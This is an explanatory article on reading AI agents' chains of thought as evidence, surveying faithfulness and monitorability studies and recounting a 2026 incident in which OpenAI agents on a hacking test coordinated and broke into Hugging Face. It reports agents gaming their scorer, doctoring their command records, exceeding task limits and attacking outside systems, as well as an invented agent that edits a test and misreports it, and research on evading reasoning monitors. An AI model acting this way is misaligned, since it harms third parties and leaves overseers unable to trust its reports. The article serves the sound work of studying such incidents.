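# Chain-of-Thought Reasoning as Evidence in Investigations of AI Misbehaviour

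## What is a chain of thought, and what does an investigator want from it?

A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes to work through a problem before it answers or acts. A reasoning model is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that developers have trained to do this. Many reasoning models now run as agents, which pursue a task over hours or days by running commands on a computer. When an agent does something nobody wanted, its chain of thought is often the best clue to why.

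*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on the reasoning of roughly 1,300 OpenAI agents to explain how hundreds of them came to hack Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can and will do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

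The agents' reasoning and their messages to one another showed why they broke in, which a list of their commands would not have done. They had already worked out how to derive the answers to the test they were taking, and most were looking for clues about the program that would score them. The journalist who writes the technology newsletter Platformer had believed since the attack that they broke in to steal the answers, and the break-in would have looked much the same if that had been the motive.

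Even grading an incident requires evidence of this sort, because the commands alone can't establish what the agent knew. METR (2026), for example, rates an incident partly by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond what its user intended, and partly by the steps it took to avoid detection.

### How a model comes to reason in writing

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, x₁ to xₜ, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The model produces all its text this way, including its reasoning.

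A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers and across to later positions in the text, but never back down. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes it out as a token, which then enters at the bottom layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, has to pass through the written text. They describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

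To multiply 4,738 by 296, for example, a model might write that 4,738 × 300 is 1,421,400, then that 4,738 × 4 is 18,952, and then subtract to get 1,402,448. When it subtracts, it reads both partial results from the text it has already written, so changing a digit in one of them will probably change the answer. In that sense the text is part of the calculation, unlike an explanation added afterwards, which would only describe it.

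Developers strengthen this habit with reinforcement learning. They give the model problems whose outcome a program can check, let it write freely while working on them, score the outcome, and adjust the model so that the kind of writing that preceded a good score becomes more likely. In the pure form of the method, nobody grades the reasoning. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in a final answer, including an intention to misbehave. This is the main reason to give it more weight than the explanation a model gives when asked afterwards what it was doing.

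The argument depends on its premise, which training can weaken. If a developer trains final answers to please human raters, the reasoning can also shift somewhat towards pleasing them, because the model produces both with largely the same internal machinery. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and they think this may explain an oddity in their case. The agents put great effort into doctoring the record of their commands to fool the scorer, but showed no interest in doctoring their reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read.

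The written reasoning may also leave out some of the relevant thinking. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks where a model needs to think in writing from tasks where it merely tends to. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise describes reasoning as a necessary part of the computation only when the task is sufficiently difficult. An investigator should therefore expect a break-in that takes days of planning to leave a good deal of that planning in the text, but a model may choose a misleading title for a file without writing anything about it, because the choice takes almost no thought.

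### What a transcript contains

Investigators work from transcripts. A transcript is the record of one agent's run, with its reasoning, its actions and what those actions returned.

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that miscalculates delivery dates. The program comes with tests, which compare its output with the correct date. At the start of the run, the agent opens an instruction file that includes the line "Do not change the tests." After an hour of failed repairs, it writes in its chain of thought: "Leap-year case still fails. Owner doesn't want tests changed. Could just change the expected date. Keep note short." It then runs a command that changes the expected date in the failing test. The computer reports that all tests pass. The agent files the change with the note "minor clean-up" and tells the owner, "The delivery-date bug is fixed and all tests pass."

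Only the four clipped sentences about the leap year are chain of thought. The command is an action, and the computer's report is its result. The note is a message to anyone who looks through the project's history, and the last line is the final answer. The command establishes that the test changed, whatever the agent wrote beforehand. The agent may have shaped the note and the final answer for their readers, but the reasoning has no intended reader, at least if training went as described above.

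When the record is long, it is easy to mistake a plan in the reasoning for an action. One agent in the Hugging Face case wrote "We'll honor" about a promise to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, and Wijk and colleagues could not confirm whether the agent ran it. Their database of messages between agents also probably includes some that an agent wrote and tried to send but that never went through.

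The *raw* chain of thought is the text as the model generated it. Users of commercial services mostly see a summary instead, which rewrites the reasoning as readable prose and leaves much of it out. In the invented case, a summary might read "The agent considers updating the test expectations", which is true but omits the one sentence an investigator would care about.

Raw reasoning can be hard to understand. One line from the incident, "No B. This is concerning. Could contact A/E", makes sense only if the reader knows from the surrounding text that B was another agent, which had stopped replying. Wijk and colleagues read the raw text on OpenAI's premises and put more than a hundred raw snippets in their private report to the company. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly braces and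 adding angle brackets where they were unsure what a passage meant. Readers of the published report must therefore rely on the punctuation to tell the agent's words from the investigators' understanding of them.

Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should let users see the chain of thought, and made no recommendation either way. More readers would catch more problems. But a company embarrassed by its models' visible reasoning would have a strong incentive to train that reasoning until it looked safe, which would make it much weaker evidence.

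### Watching and reading afterwards

Most research on chains of thought concerns live monitoring. A monitor is an automated system that reads an agent's reasoning as it works and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. It has to be quick, but it can be crude. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms may still be useful if the model can easily try again.

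An investigator starts work after the harm is done, and wants to explain it more than to detect it. By then the investigator knows the outcome, can check a stated plan against the commands that followed, and can compare hundreds of agents that faced the same choice. But a false alarm does more damage than it would in live monitoring, since it may be published as a finding about what the agents intended.

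Investigators who read transcripts after the fact can also miss incidents entirely. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops Claude, used AI agents to search for transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the open internet. The company scanned around 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three break-ins in July 2026. In August, while gathering material for METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked and found a fourth incident, from January.

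### Four kinds of claim

From the invented transcript an investigator might draw any of these conclusions, each harder to support than the one above it:

1. The agent wrote that the owner did not want the tests changed.
2. The agent had that information when it changed the test.
3. The information influenced what it did next: it called the change "minor clean-up" *because* it took the change to be unwanted.
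4. The model has a lasting disposition to hide changes that it takes to be unwanted.

Checking what an agent wrote is trivial with the raw text of one short run. It was harder in the Hugging Face case. The investigators kept seeing the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' reasoning and messages and thought it meant a stage in some large joint project. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was an agent's name.

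To show that the agent *had the information*, an investigator looks for where the agent got it, which here is the instruction file it opened an hour earlier. The written sentence also helps, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and in a long run an early instruction may have dropped out of view. If the agent restates the rule just before breaking it, the rule was still available to it. But an agent can also confidently write something false. Many agents in the incident reasoned at length about a scorer that would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI was running no such check. The agents' belief in the scorer explains much of what they did, but we can't say they *knew* about it. An agent may also have information and never write it down.

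Influence is easy to misjudge. The sentence about the owner comes before the evasive note, but that order doesn't establish that the sentence led the model to write the note. This model might call everything "minor clean-up". Korbak and colleagues recommend testing for influence by changing the text. Here, an investigator could delete the sentence about the owner, rerun the model a hundred times from that point, and count how often the evasive note comes back. If it comes back just as often, the sentence did not influence the note. The *rule* might still have done so, since it remains in the instruction file, so a careful tester would also remove it from the file and count again. Without a test like this, a reason in the text is only a possible cause. Models also sometimes act on things they leave out of their reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their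 reasoning process* reports an experiment in which models often used a planted hint without mentioning it.

To say that a model has a disposition is to predict how it would behave in runs that have not happened. One transcript is little evidence for such a prediction, and even a thousand transcripts of agents in the same situation don't show how the model would behave with an easier task or higher stakes. To find out, an investigator needs access to the model to test it in new situations. Wijk and colleagues had no such access, because OpenAI had locked away the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. The agreed scope of their investigation also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training.

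People often make claims about a model's character on thin evidence. After its four incidents, Anthropic spoke of "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic may well be right, but its claim is still a hypothesis to test, because the evidence is four incidents across several models, with the trait appearing "to varying degrees", according to Asianet Newsable.

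### What the reasoning answered in 2026

Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote on X that he thought the team had reached a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics. The topics he named were whether the agents knew that what they were doing was undesired, how they reasoned about helping other AIs, and what deception they engaged in and how they thought about it.

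Whether the agents knew is a question about information, and a plain statement in the reasoning, with a traceable source, is strong evidence for answering it. How they reasoned about helping is a question about what they wrote. It becomes a question about influence only if someone also claims that they helped *because* of that reasoning. Deception is the hardest to establish, because it requires both a misleading act and evidence of whom the agent meant to mislead. None of these three questions is about lasting dispositions.

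The word "aggregate" also matters, because an aggregate claim is about agents in general. It can still be right when a fair number of transcripts have been misread, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction. It gives much less assurance about a single agent on a particular occasion.

Greenblatt was otherwise rather gloomy. He half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", because there was so much text that the team had to rely on AI agents to read it, and their output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team's understanding of the goals of the agents under investigation changed greatly during the last visit. He also listed what had made this case easier than later ones may be. The agents under investigation reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, there were fewer of them than there will be in future, and they were not in general much more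 capable than people. The team also had no strong reason to expect the AIs helping with the reading to sabotage the investigation. In their report, he and his co-authors are more guarded on that last point. They say they cannot rule out that the model behind those helpers misled them, since it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

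## Does the written reasoning show what drove the model's action?

It often does, and how far an investigator can count on it depends mainly on whether the model needed the writing in order to act. Researchers call the property *faithfulness*, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what influenced the model's answer or action. It is awkward to measure, because nobody has a separate record of the model's real reasons to hold the text against. The usual way round this is to plant a reason. Researchers ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint added to the prompt, and pick out the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. In those cases the hint presumably made the difference, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The score is a simple fraction:

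faithfulness = (switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer)

### Planted hints

The method dates from 2023, before current reasoning models existed. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples before the real question. They arranged the examples to favour one answer, for instance by always putting the correct option in the same position. The models followed the pattern but did not mention it when explaining their answers.

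In the same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, interfered with the reasoning instead of the question. They cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and made it answer, or inserted a mistake into one sentence and let it continue. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model was probably not relying on the written reasoning. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion, probably because the larger model could more often answer without reasoning.

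The best-known result with reasoning models comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which tested six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a harder set in graduate-level science. In some versions, the user suggested an answer or the model appeared to have already given it. In others, the answer was in the question's metadata or in what looked like the grader's code. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to a lack of space.

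Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. They trained models in environments where the hack was to follow a hint. The models used the hints more as training went on, but according to Young they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This result is especially worrying for investigators because reward hacking is the kind of behaviour they look for. But the hack was easy, since the model only had to choose the option the hint pointed to.

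Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The same six kinds of hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. So the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet should not be generalized to other reasoning models.

The exact percentages are also unreliable. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was a user suggesting an answer, some classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Whether a passage "acknowledges" an influence is evidently a matter of judgement, and an investigation that uses AI models to label its transcripts has the same problem.

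Young's comparison of the reasoning with the final answers is more useful in practice. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports an extreme case in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In 819 affected cases, none of its answers mentioned the hint, although its reasoning did in 93.0% of them. Young's conclusion that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user seems too strong. Answers are short, and most people asking a question did not ask how the model reached its answer. The keyword search also counts passages that mention a hint only to dismiss it. Whatever the explanation, an investigator who had only the agents' final reports would miss a great deal that the chains of thought contain.

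### What an unmentioned hint means

A chain of thought that omits the hint could be a false account of how the model reached its answer, or a true but incomplete one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test does not distinguish between the two. In their experiments on three small non-reasoning models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the standard test classified at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful.

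Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of sixteen would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance came close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. The rise is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in just 13% of its runs on every question would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen. When the hint was conveyed through metadata, or by marking the right option with black squares, extra sampling hardly raised the chance of a mention.

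Their other experiment is more convincing. Call the plain question x and the question with the hint x_h. Let c be the reasoning the model writes for the plain question, and c_h the reasoning it writes when the hint is present but goes unmentioned. Because a program can feed a model any question together with any reasoning, the researchers could mix the pairs and record p, the probability that the model then gives the hinted answer:

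direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct and indirect effects are both averages over many questions. The direct effect is how much the hint changes the answer when the reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is how much the altered reasoning changes the answer when the hint is removed from the question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and every set of questions, so the opinion influenced answers through the reasoning even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor.

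Suppose the hint favours B, and the model writes three arguments for B and none for A. A reader could predict the answer from these arguments, and they did help to produce it, but they do not show why the model looked for arguments for B. Similarly, the reasons in an agent's transcript can contribute to its action without showing why the agent looked for those reasons.

### Reasoning the model needs

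Korbak and colleagues object that faithfulness tests of this kind do not separate what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write. For example, a model can use a professor's opinion without mentioning it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, therefore made the planted influence harder to use by requiring several steps of arithmetic to act on it. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, report that after this change no influence went unacknowledged in the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues also told models to evade a monitor reading their reasoning, and the models succeeded only with detailed instructions on how to do so or with repeated attempts.

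This largely reconciles the two sets of results. Chen and colleagues found that models often leave out of their reasoning influences that need no working out, while Emmons and colleagues tested influences that do need it and found that models can't leave them out. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, makes the same distinction in the research on reward hacking, concluding that models often reveal the intention when a hack takes many steps and a lot of exploration, but frequently don't when the hack is direct.

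Duzan and Stickland tested the idea on messier material and got a less clear result. They gave seven models everyday choices, such as which of two airlines to book, along with an irrelevant detail that weighed against the model's usual choice. In the plain version, the prompt said that one airline's parent company had broken the law on wages. In the harder version, the model had to infer the link to a wage violation from separate statements: the airline operated under licence from a second company, the second company contracted its ground handling to a third, and the third had paid a fine for withholding overtime. The chains used in the experiment were longer than this example, and their links were scattered through the prompt. The researchers checked that the models could follow them when allowed to reason in writing and mostly could not otherwise.

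When the detail changed the model's choice, a monitor that read the reasoning detected the detail's influence 12% of the time in the plain version and 51% of the time in the harder one, where the model had to write in order to use the detail. The detection rate rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5 but barely changed for Grok 3 Mini, from 31% to 33%.

One possible reason it is only half is that the model needs the text to *find out* that the airline is connected to withheld wages, but doesn't need any text to let that fact decide its choice. It can write out every step that links the airline to the wages, then explain that it prefers the other airline's departure time. With arithmetic, the working probably leads straight to the answer and leaves less room for this. If so, when a model has to reason in writing, the transcript will contain certain information but is less certain to show how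 much weight the model gave it. Of the four kinds of claim above, this helps to establish that an agent had the information, and only sometimes that the information influenced what it did.

The line between the two kinds of reasoning also depends on the model, because one model may need to work out in writing what another can do without it. Chains of six links were enough to make most of the models reason in writing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could handle shorter chains without doing so and needed fifteen links.

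In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the distinction using the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which they could record because both models are open-weight. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from this activity. They also cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, much as Lanham and colleagues had done, and used another AI model to infer from the text so far which answer the first model had settled on.

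On MMLU, where many questions mainly test recall, the probe could identify the final answer far earlier than the reader of the text could. The model had settled on an answer but kept writing as though it were still deciding. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*. They measured the difference between how fast the probe and the reader gained accuracy as the reasoning went on, where a value near zero means both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on a hard subset of GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227, so even on hard questions its text did not fully keep up with its internal state.

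They also found that visible changes of mind, where a model backtracks or suddenly notices something, appeared almost only in responses where the probe also registered a large shift. This is mildly reassuring about passages in which an agent appears to reconsider. But the finding links the two only at the level of whole responses, and the evidence was inconsistent on whether the shift came at the same moment as the words. An investigator therefore can't safely use a sentence like "wait, this isn't right" to tell when an agent changed its mind.

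### What a reader can detect

The written reasoning is enough for an investigator if a reader can tell from it whether the behaviour has some property of interest. Researchers call this *monitorability*, and it doesn't require a faithful account of everything that went on in the model. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built a broad set of tests for it in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and later researchers have reused them. The tests fall into three types.

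- **Intervention tests** extend the planted hint. Researchers change something in the input, establish that the model's behaviour changed in response, and check whether a monitor can infer the influence from the reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of Guan and colleagues' evaluations, lists among the interventions an incentive to answer questions wrongly on purpose and stored information about a user that could sway a recommendation.
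- **Process tests** concern the route to a solution. If every correct solution to a problem has to go through a certain theorem, as in the example in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the monitor should be able to find the theorem in the reasoning.
- **Outcome-property tests** concern what the model produced. A monitor reads the reasoning and predicts, for example, whether the resulting program cheats on its tests.

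*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses a measure related to the process tests. It rates reasoning on whether a person can follow it and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The leading models it examined did well by this standard. But a chain of thought can include every step towards a result and still omit the model's reason for pursuing it.

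Guan and colleagues score monitors by g-mean², the share of real cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 85% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. A monitor that flags every case catches 100% but clears none, so it scores zero. This measure is better for after-the-fact work than the rate of acknowledgement because it also penalises false accusations. Across their tests, they report overall scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for leading reasoning models and find that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor.

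Duzan and Stickland think that scores like these overstate how well the method works, because in much of the existing research the prompt tells the model to hide something or gives it a reason to. So they compared prompts that only mentioned a detail, like the remark about the airline's parent company, with prompts that told the model to act on the same detail and hide that it had done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 then looked for the detail's influence in the cases where it had changed what the model did.

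| Task | Detected when the detail simply stood in the prompt | Detected when the prompt said to use the detail and hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as booking a flight | 16% | 62% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | 60% |
| Choosing a software library for a program | 93% | 94% |

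The models were easier to catch when they were told to hide something, because they kept mentioning that instruction in their reasoning. On the g-mean² measure, the versions without such an instruction scored 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81, in the order of the table, so three of the four fall well short of Guan and colleagues' range.

The last row of the table is as important as the first. It shows that the models nearly always wrote down that a remark about a library's treatment of its contributors had put them off the library, though nothing compelled them to. A model can often think out loud in one kind of task and hardly ever in another, so a rate measured in one is a poor guide to the rate in another.

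Small changes to the setting can also affect what the reasoning reveals. Duzan and Stickland added a standing instruction, of the sort a company might well use, telling the model to base its analysis on practical factors such as price and timing. The instruction was meant to reduce bias, but models switched airlines almost as often as before, and detection fell from 16% to 5%. An investigator should therefore read an agent's standing instructions before concluding anything from what its reasoning leaves out.

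In a real incident, an investigator might find less in the reasoning than the monitor did, because the monitor was told exactly which detail to look for and investigators usually don't know that. But for the three Claude models, the monitor had only a summary of the reasoning, so an investigator with the raw text might find more.

### Agents and long tasks

All of these planted influences sit in a prompt, but an agent gets much of its information while it works, from files, web pages and the output of its own commands. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the location of an influence affects how faithful the reasoning is. In one of their scenarios, a model gets a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with evidence of the user's political leanings.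 The evidence appears, in the same wording, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. It is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model must infer the leanings.

The researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a *decision* to tailor the answer to the user, which is stricter than counting mentions. All 15 open-weight models in the study recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, and also when it came as raw material. The drop for tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for the larger OLMo model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The researchers also gave transcripts to GPT-5.6-Luna and asked it to detect the tailoring. Access to the chain of thought detectably helped it only when the evidence had come in the user's message.

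Some of this may be an artefact. Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the planted preference, but each topic had only two sides, so some may have matched by coincidence. In those cases there was no decision to follow the preference for the reasoning to record. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out questions on which a model already took a firm position without the evidence, but they could not eliminate it. If models attend less to tool results, more of the matches there would be coincidences, which would explain part of the gap.

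The finding is still relevant to agents, because incidents involve a lot of material from tools. If an agent reads in a log file that a server is unguarded and then attacks that server, it may well describe the attack in its reasoning without mentioning that the file prompted it. The investigator has to look for the connection in the order of events.

Findings from single questions may not hold for tasks that last for days, however. Korbak and colleagues complained in 2025 that faithfulness tests typically cover only simple question answering, and the 2026 experiments described here do little to change that. Gema and colleagues' agent makes a single tool call, which the researchers wrote for it. For longer work, Duzan and Stickland point to SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which agents carry out an ordinary job while secretly attempting a harmful one. The agents frequently reveal the secret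 task in their reasoning, but they had been told to misbehave, and Duzan and Stickland found influences easiest to detect under that condition.

In many individual cases, agents have also stated what they were doing. Korbak and colleagues quote "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", but add that it is unclear how much of this openness comes from a need to reason in writing and how much from habit.

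### What an investigator can expect to find

A break-in takes many steps, so much of the planning should be in the written reasoning, and the investigator can often confirm that the agent used what it wrote. If the agent works out a password in its reasoning from two clues and types that password in the next command, the reasoning almost certainly contributed to the action. The experiments support giving such passages a lot of weight, more than how rarely models acknowledge planted hints would suggest.

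Remarks about whether an action is acceptable deserve more caution than plans do. An agent may write that a target is "probably in scope" just before attacking it. The attack could succeed only if the agent's plan was roughly right, but the agent might have run the same commands even if the remark had been false or missing. The remark does show that the question of permission came up, but it may have had no more effect on the outcome than the last few paragraphs of reasoning have on the answer to an easy MMLU question.

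An agent's motive is harder to discover than its method. A model doesn't need to reason in order to prefer one target to another or want a high score, so it can act on such a motive without writing anything down. Agents often state their motives, but nothing in how they work requires it, and a stated motive can be genuine without being the only one. A simple shortcut may leave equally little trace in the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a shortcut that its tests are designed to catch, in which a model asked to repair a faulty program submits a table of the expected outputs instead, while its reasoning reads like an honest analysis of the fault. The cheating is obvious from the program, but someone who read only the chain of thought would miss it.

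If hundreds of agents share a motive and each mentions it only occasionally, it will probably appear in at least one transcript. But agents that run on the same model may all leave out the same thing, as Zaman and Srivastava's models did with the black squares however often they were sampled. How strongly a motive's absence from the transcripts counts against it depends on how often the model would have mentioned the motive if it had been there. In these experiments, that ranged from about one time in twenty to nearly always.

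## What happened in the Hugging Face incident, and what record did the investigators have?

The Hugging Face incident gave investigators far more reasoning to read than any of these experiments did. It began with a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can hack. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they got in any other way.

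OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the most its models could do. On 7 July 2026 it began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. Most of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on the unreleased model that OpenAI has since locked away (hereafter "the internal model"). Nearly all the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

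Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this unintended problem affects 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An agent that had an impossible task and a budget that let it run for days had little left to try except cheating.

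### From 8 to 13 July

The agents could all install software from a shared internal package store. Agents in earlier runs had left one another notes there since May, and in late June some had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July after an outage, which wiped the notes. Testing resumed the next day. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of agents messaging one another.

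Late on 8 July (all times are UTC), an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same store, and left a note there asking for ideas. This agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, had started the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and they would have passed if they had submitted it. But they had got the idea from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and notice that they had not used the intended flaw. An agent that had seen its calculated flag too early considered itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it. No such check existed, but the agents spent the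 next few days trying to get past it.

On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a newly arrived agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The published report calls this agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the rest of its name. It began to organise the others and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents tried to replace the software they were meant to break into with an easier version. Others looked for ways to interfere with the scorer or falsify the record of what they had done. Agents also broke into a computing environment that another company's customer was renting, which gave them easier access to the internet.

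The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it hosts records of other AI agents attempting similar tests, which might contain clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Before dawn on 11 July the same agent extracted private data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. By about 16:00 another agent could run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. About 1,200 agents used the board that week, and about 700 joined the attack.

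At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators picked out as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process killed the runs. The remaining agents continued and copied some of Hugging Face's private source code early on 13 July. Hugging Face shut them out that day. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents had learned nothing there that would help them fool the scorer.

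Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents might be responsible, a week after the attack had ended.

### Messages and transcripts

Investigators had two main bodies of evidence. One was OpenAI's copy of the message board, made on 20 July. It contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments, because the agents had to cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. Reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

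The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Many are several million tokens long. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, so one person could not have carefully read even a single long transcript during the investigation.

The message board and the transcripts are most useful together. A message on the board shows what one agent told the others. Once an investigator traces it to a transcript, the reasoning around it may show why the agent sent it, and other transcripts show which agents read it and what they did next.

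That kind of tracing depends on knowing the order of events, and the transcripts gave only approximate times for the start and end of each run. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times in between from moments when an agent saw the current time, for example in a reply from a website. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, and the test overrepresented stretches where the agent had seen the time often. An argument that depends on one agent acting a few minutes before another therefore needs evidence beyond these timestamps.

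### How complete was the record?

On their first visit to OpenAI, at the end of July, the investigators received about 80 transcripts and then, at their request, about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of vulnerabilities the agents had used.

To find out how much this selection missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found transcripts for six of the fifteen. It also repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, of which about 300 were very clearly about the attack, and found transcripts for 25% of those 300. Allowing for some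 matches that the search had missed, the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

Neither OpenAI nor the investigators explain why the keywords missed so much. It was partly because 285 transcripts could not have covered 700 attackers. The keywords also reflected what OpenAI already knew about the break-in, and would probably have missed agents that contributed in ways nobody had thought to search for. Transcripts chosen for signs of an intrusion also can't show how common it was for agents to join one, because that requires transcripts of agents that could have joined and didn't.

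For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's location. There were 1,196, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators then drew a new sample of 100 messages and had an analysis agent, an AI agent that helped them search the transcripts, look for who wrote each one. The analysis agent found the exact action that had written 93 of the messages. It matched six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and found neither the agent nor the action for the remaining one.

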